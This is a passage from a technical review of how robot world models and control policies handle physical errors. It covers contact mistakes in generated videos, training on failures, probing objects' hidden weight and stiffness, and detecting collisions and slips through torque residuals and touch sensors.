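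The contact errors recorded in *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) include videos in which an object rises while the gripper grasps empty space. Human annotators found contact errors in 19.7% of the videos from Cosmos3 Nano, the best of five generators on this measure, and in 80.5% of those from Wan2.2 5B, a general video generator. The study gave 13 models a first image and a written instruction for each of 300 tasks, and scored the videos with a model trained on human ratings. All 13 did worst on contact and on a closely related check, whether objects move and rest as the forces on them allow. Even the three best models failed each of these checks in 14% to 17% of videos.

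Cosmos 3 failed the contact check in 42% of videos but followed the instruction in 89%, so at least 31% of its videos followed the instruction while breaking the rules of contact. Given an instruction such as "pick up the cup", the model often shows the task succeeding without the contact needed to make it succeed. The difference between this 42% and the annotators' 19.7% shows how much such rates depend on the tasks and the judge.

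Some errors are so brief that an overall rating misses them. In an example from *RoboGaze* (2026), a hand passes through a cup for 0.7 seconds, and an automatic judge still gives the video 4 out of 5 for physical consistency. Vision-language models asked to look for errors often report ones that aren't there. On error-free videos, they correctly reported no errors only 17% of the time on average. The full *RoboGaze* method, which re-examines each reported error in a second step, raised this to 85%.

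A model's predicted video can be plausible and still be wrong. If it shows the fingers touching the fruit before the fruit rises, it can pass the contact test even though the real gripper missed. Only comparing the video with the real outcome, as in WorldOracle, would reveal the error.

### When the picture does not settle the outcome

A model trained on many failures may still lack the information it needs to predict the next one. For example, the wall that Thorpe and colleagues simulated slides or tips depending on friction, which the image does not show.

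Thorpe and colleagues used V-JEPA 2, a world model from Meta, to plan how to push this wall. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of the future image instead of a video. The planner tries many series of movements and chooses the one whose predicted description is closest to that of a goal image. This comparison does not include friction, mass or the arm's force limits. When the researchers changed the wall's material to concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt, although a heavier wall responds differently to the same movement.

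The same problem occurs in pouring. To pour half a glass of a liquid as thick as honey, the robot has to keep the glass tilted for longer than it would with water. If its model predicted that the liquid would pour like water, the robot would stop too early.

Other tests used a ball that rolls down a ramp into blocks, jelly walls or a cup of water. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given a still image and a description of the collision, usually named the right effects, such as sloshing water. But it often wrote only that the cup might tip over, although the cup did tip over in the simulation. Some of that caution is reasonable, since the image doesn't show the friction under the cup. The video generator LTX-2 produced smooth videos in which the ball and cup did not move as the collision required. Thorpe and colleagues tested only a few simulated scenes and mostly describe the results in words, so the tests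 are evidence that such errors occur but don't measure how often.

### Invalid actions that follow from a model's structure

Action policies can produce physically impossible movements even when they have all the relevant information. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Visual-Language-Action Models*, argue that some of these errors follow from how the policies are built. Their theory covers only models that choose movements, so it does not explain why a video model shows a false grasp. Many visual-language-action models (VLAs) turn random noise into a movement, much as a video model turns noise into a video. A small change in the noise causes only a small change in the movement. Soh and Lim describe three barriers for such policies.

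The topological barrier appears when there are separate groups of valid movements. To reach a microwave behind a kitchen island, a robot can go left or right. If some noise values produce a path to the left and others a path to the right, then values in between must produce a path through the island. For two equally likely routes, Soh and Lim's bound on the probability $H$ of an invalid movement simplifies to

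$$H \ge 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{W}{L}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $W$ is half the width of the forbidden gap between the two groups, and $L$ is the greatest rate at which the movement can change with the noise. If $W/L$ is 0.1, at least 8% of movements are invalid. A policy can avoid this by always going left, or by making a discrete choice between left and right before it generates the path.

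The precision barrier concerns tasks such as putting a round peg into a hole. Six numbers describe the peg's position and orientation, but near the hole only its depth and its rotation about its own axis can vary freely. The other four numbers have to be almost exactly right. If the tolerance halves and the policy's outputs stay as spread out as before, the chance of success falls to about a sixteenth of what it was. Precise work is still possible because a policy can concentrate its outputs over many small refinement steps, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

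The horizon barrier is the way risks compound over a long task. If each of 100 steps has at most a 99% chance of keeping the goal within reach, the whole task succeeds at most 37% of the time. A dropped object counts as a failure in this calculation only if too little time remains to pick it up again.

Checking plans before acting can help, but each extra plan checked is another chance to approve a bad one. If the checker approves bad plans at a rate $\varepsilon$ and examines up to $q$ plans, the risk of acting on a bad plan is at most $q\varepsilon$. With ten plans and an error rate of 1%, the risk is at most 10%. A world model that approves 79% of failing actions, as Cosmos Policy did, is nearly useless as a checker.

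The theory assumes that the robot knows the full state of its surroundings and that each action has one certain result, so it doesn't account for the hidden weight of a carton. The topological argument also doesn't apply to policies that choose between discrete options, and it gives no error rate for a particular VLA unless someone measures $W$ and $L$. In Soh and Lim's experiments, however, diffusion and flow-matching models produced more invalid actions as the number of separate groups grew, as the theory predicts.

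### Training on failures

Developers can address a shortage of failures in the training data by producing more of them. *ProWorld* (2026) describes replaying successful simulated grasps with the arm shifted to one side. A replay counts as a missed grasp only if the object rises by less than a set threshold of at most 5 cm. *WorldGuide* (2026) also describes collecting failures from half-trained policies, because these often go wrong at the decisive moment, for example by letting go too soon.

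Zhao and colleagues trained Cosmos3 Nano on simulated grasps, nearly half of which failed. The model's error in the object's position fell by 28%, and by 35% for objects that were not in the new training data. Most of the gain came from the data, and the rest from a training method that gives extra weight to the contact area. But the same training raised DreamDojo's error in predicting objects from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels, even though its predictions of the gripper improved.

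The mix of training examples also matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced half of the successful examples with grasps in which the gripper closed without securing the object, the error on such grasps fell by 18%, but the error on successful holding rose by about 3%.

Xu and colleagues chose their failures to close the gap identified in their proof. They used the changed demonstrations, in which a successful and a failed attempt begin identically and then diverge, so the model can no longer fit the data while ignoring the action. The comparison models had the same amount of further training, but without the changed demonstrations:

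| | Without changed demonstrations | With changed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions predicted to succeed (simulation) | 80% | 30% |
| Successful actions predicted to fail (simulation) | 31% | 38% |
| Failing actions predicted to succeed (real arm) | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Tasks the robot completed (simulation) | 96.4% | 94.8% |

In three repeat runs of the simulated training, the 30% figure in the first row was higher, at up to 43%. The figures for the real arm come from an automatic measure of whether the predicted image looks more like a success or a failure. This measure probably overstates false successes. It counted 13 successes in 15 predictions from a model trained only on successful demonstrations, while human raters saw 8. The raters saw none in the 15 predictions from the repaired model.

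Training on ordinary failures helped much less. Xu and colleagues compared 140 changed demonstrations that failed with 140 failures from a policy's own attempts. After training on the changed demonstrations, the model assigned successful actions a value 0.124 higher than failing ones, compared with only 0.014 higher after training on the policy's failures. The shared beginnings may explain this, but the two sets also differed in the kind and timing of the failures.

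More pessimistic predictions are not necessarily better. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the original model rarely predicted success for a failing action only because it predicted failure for almost everything, and the new training didn't change that. Xu and colleagues also found no statistically clear improvement in control when the repaired model chose the best of several candidate actions. In another simulator, training on failed grasps reduced a robot's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, although longer training raised it to 26. That model also generates the robot's actions, so it may have learned to imitate some of the failures.

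### Adding touch

Touch data can reveal a contact that the camera misses, but a model trained on them still needs examples of failure. The model in *DexTacWAM* (2026) predicts touch readings as well as images, which substantially improved its handling of tasks with a lot of contact. However, it was trained only on successes. Its predictions generally stayed plausible until the robot first missed a grasp or dropped something, then got worse. This finding comes from looking through examples, not from a measured error rate.

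Touch readings also come too late to help a planner choose between two grasps, but once the fingers close, the robot can treat a mismatch between predicted and measured touch as a sign that the grasp may have failed.

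## How can a robot measure a hidden property before it commits to an action?

A robot choosing between two grasps has no touch readings yet, but it can get some by first making a small, deliberate movement, such as lifting a carton a few centimetres before carrying it away. Roboticists call this probing.

### Weighing an object with the arm

A robot arm can weigh an object because its motors have to hold up whatever is in the gripper. In PhysCaP, a system Lin and colleagues published in August 2026, the arm moves to a pose 15 cm above the object, waits for vibrations to settle and records the torque at each joint. It then picks up the object, returns to the same pose and records the torques again. The torque needed to hold up the arm itself is the same both times, so the difference comes from the object.

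For a single joint at a horizontal distance $r$ from the object, the object's mass is $\Delta\tau/(g\,r)$, where $\Delta\tau$ is the rise in the joint's torque. If the shoulder is 0.5 m from the object horizontally and its torque rises from 6.0 to 7.8 newton metres, the mass is 1.8/(9.8 × 0.5), or about 0.37 kg.

Each joint gives a slightly different answer because the readings are noisy. PhysCaP combines them:

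$$\hat{m} = \frac{J_z \cdot \Delta\tau}{g\,|J_z|^2}$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ lists the torque differences, and $J_z$ lists how far the gripper rises per radian of each joint's rotation. In this example, that is the joint's horizontal distance from the object. If the elbow is 0.3 m away and its torque rises by 0.95 newton metres, the elbow alone would give a mass estimate of 0.32 kg. The formula gives 0.36 kg for both joints together, which is closer to the estimate from the shoulder because the shoulder has more leverage.

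Leverage also affects accuracy. The formula is valid wherever the object lies, but an arm measures weight more precisely when it is stretched out. A torque error of 0.2 newton metres changes the result by about 40 g at a distance of 0.5 m and about 100 g at 0.2 m.

Lin and colleagues weighed the five objects from their VLM test fifty times each, with an average error of 38 g. That is too large for weighing the lightest object, which was 13 g, but small enough to tell an empty can from one with 200 g inside. The VLM's average error was about 150 g from an image alone, 193 g when the torque readings were added, and 135 g when the object's name was added as well. Neither change was significant. The VLM had a harder problem, because the formula also uses the arm's geometry, which raw torque readings don't include. Still, the result is a good reason to do this calculation with ordinary code.

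*Dual-Arm Box Manipulation via Online Inertial Estimation and Convex Wrench Optimization* (2026) describes weighing a box that needs two arms by adding up the forces at both hands just after lift-off. If the left hand carries 45 newtons and the right hand 33, the box weighs about 8 kg. The uneven split also suggests the contents lie nearer the left hand.

A carton full of paper may be too heavy for a robot to lift. The robot can test this by slowly raising its torque to a safe limit. If the carton hasn't moved by then, it is too heavy for the arm, and the robot can leave it alone without knowing its exact weight.

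### Working backwards from joint angles

Some arms have no torque sensors, but nearly all have joint encoders. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Object Properties Using Robot Proprioception via Differentiable Robot-Object Interaction*, weighed objects by sending a constant current to one motor for 0.6 seconds and recording how the joint angle changed. A heavier object makes the arm move less. Ignoring gravity and friction, a single joint turns through an angle of

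$$\theta = \frac{\tau\,t^2}{2\,(I + m r^2)}$$

where $\tau$ is the motor's torque, $t$ the time and $I$ the arm's own moment of inertia, its resistance to being turned faster. For a small arm with $I$ = 0.01 kg m², a reach of 0.3 m and a torque of 0.02 newton metres, a 50 g object reduces the swing from about 21 degrees to 14.

A real arm is subject to gravity and has several joints, so Chen and colleagues use a simulation instead of this formula. The software starts with an estimated mass, simulates the movement and adjusts the estimate until the simulated angles match the recorded ones as closely as possible. The simulation is differentiable, meaning that it also calculates how a small change in mass would change the angles. The software uses this to calculate whether to raise or lower the estimate. The whole calculation takes less than three seconds on a laptop.

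For four objects weighing between 10 g and 50 g, the errors were 2 to 6 g, or 10% to 20%. The robot also shook a closed container with a ball inside. The method estimated the ball's mass at 18 g, but it was 12 g. Also tracking the ball with a camera improved the estimate only to 16 g.

The same approach works for softness. The gripper squeezed two cubes for one second, and the software adjusted the simulated cubes' elastic constants until the simulated fingers moved like the real ones. It estimated that one cube was about seven times as resistant to shear as the other. Chen and colleagues checked these values by comparing the simulation with the real movement, which is weaker evidence than measuring the cubes separately.

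The method needs accurate models of the robot and the object, as well as the object's starting position. A bad first guess can also ruin the result. When the software started from 4.8 kg for a 50 g ball, it settled on 4.9 kg, so the researchers now start from five different guesses. They tested only light objects on a small arm, and a warehouse arm lifting cartons may behave differently. MIT's *System lets robots identify an object’s properties through handling* suggests uses such as sorting objects in a dark basement. Amazon partly funded the work, and two of the researchers are at Amazon Robotics, which would benefit from a way to weigh goods without new sensors.

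### Pushing, tipping and squeezing

A robot can also probe an object without picking it up. Pushing a box slowly across a table takes a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If that force is 20 newtons, the box could weigh 4 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.5, or 10 kg with a coefficient of 0.2. The single-push method from Fujii and colleagues can tell these cases apart because a heavier box is harder to accelerate.

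Tipping the box is another way to tell the two apart. If the box is 30 cm deep and the robot pushes it 40 cm above the table, a 4 kg box begins to tip at about 15 newtons and a 10 kg box at about 37. But the 10 kg box with low friction slides at 20 newtons, before it can tip. *Multi-Modal Non-Prehensile Estimation of Physical Parameters via Press-and-Pull Tipping* (Hyland and Xiao, 2026) solves this by having the arm press down on the object while pulling it, which makes it harder to slide. Combined with a separate sliding test, this gives the mass, the friction coefficient and the height of the centre of mass. The method worked on four objects, including some with curved bases that ordinary tipping could not handle.

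To measure stiffness, a gripper squeezes the object and records how quickly the force rises:

$$k = \frac{\Delta F}{\Delta d}$$

If the force rises from 1 to 3 newtons while the gripper's fingers close by 2 mm, the object's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre. Friction inside the gripper can look like resistance from an object, so PhysCaP first opens the fingers slightly and checks that the force drops. It then closes them to a set force, fits a straight line to the readings and assigns the object to one of five levels, from ultra-soft to rigid. Lin and colleagues squeezed three avocados 50 times each. The ripe one was always softer than the two unripe ones, so a single squeeze was enough to pick it out.

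### Choosing what to measure

Measuring every object on a table takes time, so a robot needs a way to choose. PhysCaP belongs to a family of systems called code-as-policy, in which a language model writes short programs that control the robot. These programs can call the weighing and squeezing routines. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fills three roles:

- The Planner checks whether any remaining measurement could change the answer to the task. If none could, exploration stops.
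- The Prioritizer ranks the possible measurements by how much uncertainty each would remove, using visual clues. It breaks ties in favour of the quicker one.
- The coding agent writes the program for the measurement at the top of the list, and the result goes back to the Planner.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks, with ten trials each. In one, the robot had to find the one empty can among two sealed and two opened ones. In another, it had to find the one ripe avocado among two green and two dark ones. In the grocery task, it had to choose the best of four cubes for the bottom of a bag. The cubes looked the same except for their colour. Two were heavy and two were light, and the right choice was the stiffer of the heavy ones.

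The table compares PhysCaP with a version that has the same measuring routines but no Planner or Prioritizer. The figures are averages over successful trials:

| Task | Measurements without planning | Measurements with PhysCaP | Time without planning | Time with PhysCaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty can | 4.0 | 2.0 | 397 s | 257 s |
| Ripe avocado | 4.0 | 2.0 | 516 s | 300 s |
| Grocery bag | 9.2 | 5.5 | 1,019 s | 573 s |

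PhysCaP cut the time by 35% to 44%. It succeeded as often as the simpler version on the cans and avocados, and more often on the grocery task, where the simpler version sometimes lost track of what it had already measured.

The Planner helped little without the Prioritizer. The robot still weighed 3.75 cans on average, and it took longer over the avocados than with no planning at all. For cans and avocados, most of the saving came from judging by appearance, since a sealed can is unlikely to be empty and a green avocado is unlikely to be ripe. These clues were reliable because the researchers set up the tasks that way, and a robot would have no such clue with a stack of identical closed cartons.

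Weighing is also slow. Each weighing that PhysCaP avoided saved about 70 seconds, although the Prioritizer was told that a weighing takes about 15. A busy warehouse could not spend a minute on every carton, but much of this delay may come from the slow test setup rather than the lift itself.

The can task also worked when Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra replaced Gemini, with a 100% success rate for each. Without the Planner and Prioritizer, these newer models still measured more cans on average (3.3 and 4.1, respectively) than Gemini did with both components (2.0).

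Lin and colleagues also built a simulated version of the can task with one empty cup and three full ones. The simulator revealed a cup's true mass once the robot had lifted it 3 cm and held it there for half a second. Over 50 trials per system, PhysCaP succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 0% for the VLA OpenVLA, 4% for π0.5 and 23% for MolmoAct2. Picking a cup at random would succeed 25% of the time if the robot never dropped a cup.

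The VLAs received no mass reading and weren't trained to look for one. Their scores confirm that a policy cannot find the empty cup without measuring, but they don't show whether a VLA could learn to measure. PhysCaP scored 74% even without planning, so nearly all of its advantage over the VLAs came from access to the measurement.

### Learning to estimate from touch

The routines in PhysCaP use hand-written formulas. *ViTacPhys*, also from August 2026, instead trains a neural network on human grasps. One person, wearing pressure sensors on three fingertips and a camera on the wrist, picked up or shook 60 everyday objects a total of 1,800 times. The network also receives a description of the object, which GPT-5.4 writes from images taken before contact. The network predicts stiffness as a number, and mass and friction coefficient as low, medium or high.

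For new objects of familiar kinds, the network chose the right mass class 87.5% of the time and the right friction class 97.5% of the time. Its stiffness estimates were off by 9% on average. Removing either the camera images or the pressure images lowered its accuracy on mass to 66%. With only GPT-5.4's description, accuracy on mass was 54%.

The researchers then adapted the network to a robotic hand and tested it on six pairs of objects that look alike but differ physically. It chose the right mass class 78% of the time. A grasping policy that used its estimates lifted and held the objects in 83% of trials, compared with 64% for a similar policy without them. It also damaged or visibly squashed fewer soft objects. With the true values instead of estimates, the success rate would have been about 92%, so better measurements would help further. The researchers, who all work at Xiaomi Robotics,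 ran only three trials per object.

This network starts estimating as soon as the fingers touch the object and updates the estimate as the grasp continues, so it needs no separate probe. But the robot must touch the object before it gets a useful estimate, and three classes are too coarse to check a carton against a 10 kg limit.

MIT's *Helping robots grasp the unpredictable* (2024) describes another learned method, a network that infers properties such as the centre of mass from the successes and failures of earlier grasps. After ten practice grasps on each of two weighted blocks, a real robot lifted one in 18 of 20 attempts and the other in 19 of 20. A version that used only the blocks' shape succeeded 8 and 15 times. The method suits objects that a robot handles repeatedly, since ten practice grasps are too many for a carton that it will lift once.

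### Evidence that needs no touch

Often someone has already weighed the object. A conveyor can have a built-in scale, and a shipping record usually lists a parcel's weight, which the robot's software can look up from the barcode. A platform scale with a sensor under each corner can also locate the centre of mass from how the load divides between the sensors. Checking a shipping record takes almost no effort and puts nothing at risk, but the record can be out of date, for example if someone has removed half the contents, and it rarely shows where the weight lies.

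A robot can also learn about an object by watching a person handle it. In *Careful with That! Observation of Human Movements to Estimate Objects Properties* (Lastrico, Carfi and colleagues, 2021), 15 volunteers moved four identical plastic glasses. Two were full to the brim with water and two held none, and in each pair one glass weighed 167 g and the other 667 g. Using a robot's camera, a neural network recognised whether a volunteer was moving a full glass about 90% of the time. This figure excludes one volunteer who handled every glass carefully; including that person lowered it by about one percentage point.

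Weight was much harder to recognise, with accuracy between 53% and 62%, depending on the network and the camera system, compared with 50% for guessing. Lastrico and colleagues suspected that the water distracted the volunteers from the weight, but the results hardly improved when they compared only glasses with water, or only those without. Half a kilogram may be too small a difference to recognise, whereas a person lifting 30 kg of paper moves very differently from one lifting a box of foam.

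People use the speed of a partner's movements to judge how heavy an object is. In *Passer Kinematic Cues for Object Weight Prediction in a Simulated Robot-Human Handover*, by Günter, Figueredo and colleagues, ten volunteers took identical-looking virtual objects from a simulated partner that moved heavier objects more slowly. After 12 to 18 handovers of each weight, the volunteers gripped heavier objects harder before the partner let go, by about 0.9 newtons for each extra 100 g. But the simulated partner took three times as long to lift 300 g as 100 g, a much clearer signal than the volunteers with the glasses gave. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) also found that people judge an object to be lighter when a robot moves it faster.

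*From Movement Kinematics to Object Properties* (2021) proposes that a robot copy the care it has observed in a person's movements, which is useful even when the robot doesn't know the object's weight. If a nurse carries a cup slowly and keeps it level, the robot can do the same without knowing what is in it.

### When is a probe worth the time?

A probe is worth making if the harm it is expected to prevent is greater than its cost in time and risk:

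$$V = p\,d\,(H - A) - C - R$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the planned action would fail, $d$ is the chance that the probe reveals this, $H$ is the cost of the failure and $A$ is the cost of the alternative, such as calling a person. $C$ is the cost of the time the probe takes, and $R$ is the expected harm from the probe itself. The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms.

Suppose 5% of closed cartons are too heavy for an arm, a dropped carton costs $100 and calling a person costs $5. A short trial lift detects 95% of the heavy cartons, and each detection saves $95. The lift takes $0.30 worth of time and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 accident, so the expected accident cost, $R$, is $0.10. The trial lift is worth 0.05 × 0.95 × $95 − $0.40, or about $4.10 per carton.

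If a shipping record lists the carton at 2 kg, and only one in 1,000 cartons with such a record is too heavy, the same trial lift costs about $0.30 more than it saves. It breaks even when the probability of failure is about 0.4%. But if the robot will carry the carton over a walkway, where a drop could cost $10,000, the trial lift is worth about $9 even with the record.

A probe is useful only if its result could change what the robot does, and the Planner in PhysCaP follows the same rule. The Prioritizer's instructions rank measurements by information and then by time, but don't consider damage. Ignoring damage was acceptable for sealed cans and plastic cubes, but it would not be for a tray of full glasses.

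### Probes that spill, crush or topple

*Active Visual Perception* (2025) warns that touching an object can damage it, hide it from view or change it in a way the robot cannot undo. It recommends touching an object only if the robot cannot safely get the information by moving its camera and the information justifies the disturbance.

Lifting an open cup to weigh it can spill the drink. Lin and colleagues avoided this in their tests by replacing the drink in a half-full can with metal coins. Keeping the lift low reduces the harm from a drop. An 8 kg carton lands with about 12 joules of energy after falling 15 cm, but less than 2 joules after falling 2 cm. The robot can also stop before the carton leaves the shelf and calculate a minimum weight from the torque it has applied so far.

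A robot can crush an object by squeezing it to test its stiffness. If the object might be as fragile as an egg or a paper cup, the robot has to stop well below the few newtons that would damage it. Even a ripe avocado may bruise after the five squeezes that PhysCaP uses for each reading.

Tipping is risky for a different reason. The safe angle depends on where the case's centre of mass is, which is what the robot is trying to find out. A case 35 cm deep and 82 cm tall falls over at about 23 degrees if its centre of mass is in the middle, but at only 16 degrees if it is 60 cm up. The robot should therefore tilt the case by only a few degrees and calculate the position of the centre of mass from the force.

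### Separate modules or end-to-end learning?

Engineers disagree about whether robots should have separate measurement modules, like the weighing routine in PhysCaP, or a single policy that learns to probe when necessary.

Rezvani, whose company develops such software, argues for a separate layer because it can use specialised sensors such as radar or touch, and saves each new robot from having to relearn basic physics. The opposing view, as Rezvani summarises it, is that larger end-to-end models will eventually learn to handle poor sensor data on their own. Companies that develop general policies, such as Physical Intelligence, would benefit if one learned model were enough. Lin and colleagues also favour modules, partly because engineers can inspect and change them. Four of the eleven researchers in Lin's group work at NVIDIA, which also develops a VLA called GR00T and so has an interest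 on both sides.

The case against end-to-end policies is largely about how developers train them. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) gives the example of opening a cupboard door halfway when the stop that limits how far it opens is hidden inside. If the teacher already knows where the stop is, the demonstrations include no exploration, so a policy that imitates them never learns to explore. Likewise, someone who knows that a carton is heavy will grip it firmly from the start. Xu suspects that demonstrations mostly record whether a task succeeded and so favour one way of moving for many objects. To correct this, Xu proposes training data in which the physical property changes the movement required.

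In *IMBench*, Maurya, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on simulated tasks, and none could sort objects by their hidden mass. But the policies received none of the force or touch readings that the simulator provides, so they had no direct way to weigh the objects. The researchers work at Manav Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the field.

Learned methods do much better when they receive the right signals. The network in *ViTacPhys* and the one trained on trial grasps both infer hidden properties without a hand-written formula. *ViTacPhys* also combines the two approaches by passing its learned estimates to the grasping policy as separate inputs.

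A fair comparison would give a VLA the arm's torque readings, train it on identical-looking objects of different weights and include demonstrations in which people test the weight first. None of these studies did that. For now, a separate module is practical because it outputs a number that the robot can compare with its payload limit and an engineer can check against a scale. But it measures only what it was built to measure, so a robot that weighs objects accurately can still break a cupboard door by pulling against a hidden catch.

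## How can a robot notice during an action that its estimate was wrong?

A robot pulling on a cupboard door can detect a hidden catch by comparing the force it measures with the force it expected. Engineers call the difference between a predicted and a measured value a residual. A carton that is heavier than estimated needs more torque than predicted, and a missed grasp puts less pressure on the fingertips than predicted.

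### Expected and measured torque

One common method, the momentum observer, estimates how much torque something outside the robot is applying to each joint. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025) adapts a 2003 version by De Luca and Mattone. A joint with moment of inertia $I$ turning at speed $\omega$ has momentum $p = I\omega$, and only a torque can change it. The robot knows the motor torque $\tau_m$, and its model predicts the torque $\tau_g$ that gravity and friction take up. The observer adds up these known torques over time and compares the result with the actual momentum:

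$$r(t) = K\left[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t (\tau_m - \tau_g + r)\,ds\right]$$

If the model is right and nothing touches the arm, the residual $r$ stays near zero. If something pushes on the arm, $r$ moves towards the outside torque at a rate set by the gain $K$. The method needs the joint's speed but not its acceleration, which is much noisier when calculated from encoder readings.

With $K$ = 50 per second, $r$ reaches 63% of a steady outside torque after 20 milliseconds. If the alarm threshold is 8 newton metres, an outside torque of 10 newton metres sets off the alarm after 32 milliseconds, and a torque of 20 newton metres sets it off after 10 milliseconds. A higher gain makes the alarm faster but also lets through more noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes how adding inertial sensors can avoid this trade-off.

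The residuals also show roughly where the contact is. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that a collision affects the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact. If the shoulder has a residual but the elbow and wrist don't, something has probably hit the upper arm. Finding the exact point can require more sensors. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) gives the example of a limb with two joints moving in a plane. A contact on this limb has three unknowns (two components of force and a position), but the joints provide only two measurements.

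### When a wrong payload looks like a collision

The observer's prediction includes the weight of the payload. Suppose an arm holds a carton 0.5 m from the shoulder, and the alarm threshold is 8 newton metres. If the carton is 2 kg heavier than estimated, the residual is 9.8 newton metres, and the robot reports a collision although nothing has hit it.

If the carton is 2 kg lighter than estimated, the error can hide a real collision. The residual is again 9.8 newton metres, as if something were lifting the arm. If the robot then raises the carton against the underside of a shelf, the shelf pushes down and cancels part of this residual. The alarm goes off only when the shelf pushes with about 36 newtons, instead of the 16 newtons that would trigger it if the weight were right. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would let even harder collisions go undetected.

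A robot can often distinguish an error in its estimate of a carton's weight from a collision. A weight error produces an unexpected torque that appears when the carton leaves the shelf and changes predictably as the arm moves, while a collision can begin at any time. Gravity also exerts no torque about a vertical axis, so if the base joint turns about one, an unexpected torque there can't come from the carton's weight, although it could come from swinging the carton.

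A force sensor at the wrist helps too. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (2022) describes subtracting the force at the gripper from the total, which leaves the force of any unexpected contact on the arm itself. But the wrist sensor measures all forces beyond the wrist, so a blow to a carton in the gripper still looks like a change in the carton's weight. The best time to correct the payload estimate is after a short trial lift, before the arm starts moving quickly.

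### How quickly a robot has to detect a slip

If a gripper loses its hold completely, the object falls 1.2 cm in 50 milliseconds and 4.9 cm in 100. Most slips begin more slowly. If friction still carries 80% of the weight, the object slides only 1 cm in the first 100 milliseconds. If the fingertips cover 2 cm of the object, the robot has about 64 milliseconds to respond to a complete loss of grip and 143 milliseconds to respond to the slower slip.

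Three kinds of signal can reveal a slip:

- Vibration: sliding surfaces repeatedly stick and release, which an accelerometer in the fingertip can detect. It also picks up vibration from the gripper's motors.
- Shear: slip is close when the ratio of sideways force to pressing force approaches the friction coefficient. A ratio of 0.4 is safe if the coefficient is 0.5 but not if it is 0.35, so the robot needs a good estimate of friction.
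- Tactile images: a small camera behind a soft fingertip tracks how the surface deforms. It can show part of the contact sliding before the whole object moves, but many of these sensors take only 20 to 60 images per second.

In *SlipSense*, Jian, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined vibration sensing with a pressure sensor that has 942 measuring points in each fingertip. The researchers work at Analog Devices, which makes accelerometers. For training, a motorised stand pulled objects through a closed gripper at 2 to 18 mm per second and measured their movement to within a fraction of a millimetre, so the researchers knew when each slip began. They trained the detector on 28 objects and tested it on nine others.

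| Test | Median delay | Readings wrongly classed as slip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects, pressure only | 85 ms | 7.5% | 84.6% |
| Familiar objects, vibration only | 19 ms | 2.1% | 84.2% |
| Familiar objects, both | 8 ms | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| New objects, both | 6 ms | 1.6% | 96.0% |
| New objects, robotic hand, two fingers | 13 ms | 1.1% | 95.9% |
| New objects, robotic hand, three fingers | 21 ms | 3.1% | 90.9% |

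The detector had no training on the robotic hand, so the last two rows are good evidence that it works on other machines. It detected 76% of slips within 23 milliseconds, including computing time. Most of the late detections were at the slowest speed, where the object moves only half a millimetre in a quarter of a second.

The detector classifies 240 readings per second, so even a false alarm rate of 1.6% could mean almost four false alarms per second if they were evenly spread, though they may come in clusters. In a further test, four people pulled on ten new objects held by the robotic hand. The detector caught all 100 slips without a false alarm, and the hand kept hold of the object in 95 trials. Neither the training nor the tests in the table included slips while a robot arm was moving, when vibration from the arm could interfere.

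Detection is only part of the delay. In the test with the hand, the grip force peaked about 50 milliseconds after detection. With a detection time of 23 milliseconds, an object in free fall would have dropped 2.6 cm by then, but one with 80% of its weight supported would have slid only about half a centimetre. *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping* (2026) reports a detection time of 20 milliseconds and about 10 more for calculations, but the robot took 100 to 400 milliseconds to respond because the data arrived in batches. The paper gives the human reflex time as about 70 milliseconds.

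Slow processing is also a problem for learned policies. *李飞飞教机器人摸麻将挤牙膏，AI终于有“手感”了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes T-Rex, a robot system that processes touch more often than vision. Simply adding touch data to an existing vision-language-action model had worked badly. T-Rex averaged a 65% success rate across 12 tasks such as moving eggs and turning light bulbs, 30 percentage points above the best comparison model.

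### Tightening, lowering or stopping

Tightening the grip, the obvious response to a slip, can crush a paper cup or push an object out of the hand. In Jian and colleagues' test, all five losses happened when the hand held a cable near the edge of the sensor and squeezed it out.

Lowering the object reduces how far it could fall and, at first, how much force the fingers need. An object accelerating downwards at 2 m/s² needs about a third less grip force than one accelerating upwards at the same rate. The robot still has to brake gently at the bottom.

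Stopping briefly reduces the load on the fingers if the robot is lifting the object, but increases it if the robot is lowering the object. A robot that freezes on every alarm can therefore turn a small slip into a drop. If a fragile object is already slipping at the highest safe grip force, the best option is usually to lower it slowly onto the nearest clear surface.

### Failure detectors for learned policies

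A VLA usually outputs movements without predicting the torque or pressure they should produce, so it provides no expected values to compare with sensor readings. Researchers have therefore built runtime monitors that use other signals. These programs check the robot's state or proposed action while the robot works, and can stop or change the action.

One signal is the policy's internal activity. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network, trained on successful and failed attempts, that reads the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) and outputs a failure score. It adds less than a millisecond of computation. On tasks outside its training, it scored a randomly chosen failed attempt higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on average, compared with 74% for the best alternative and the 50% expected from guessing.

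In one of its real-robot examples, the alarm came only after the object had slipped out of the gripper. A detector that reads the policy's activity cannot recover information the policy never had, and Xu found that VLAs encode even an object's usual weight only weakly.

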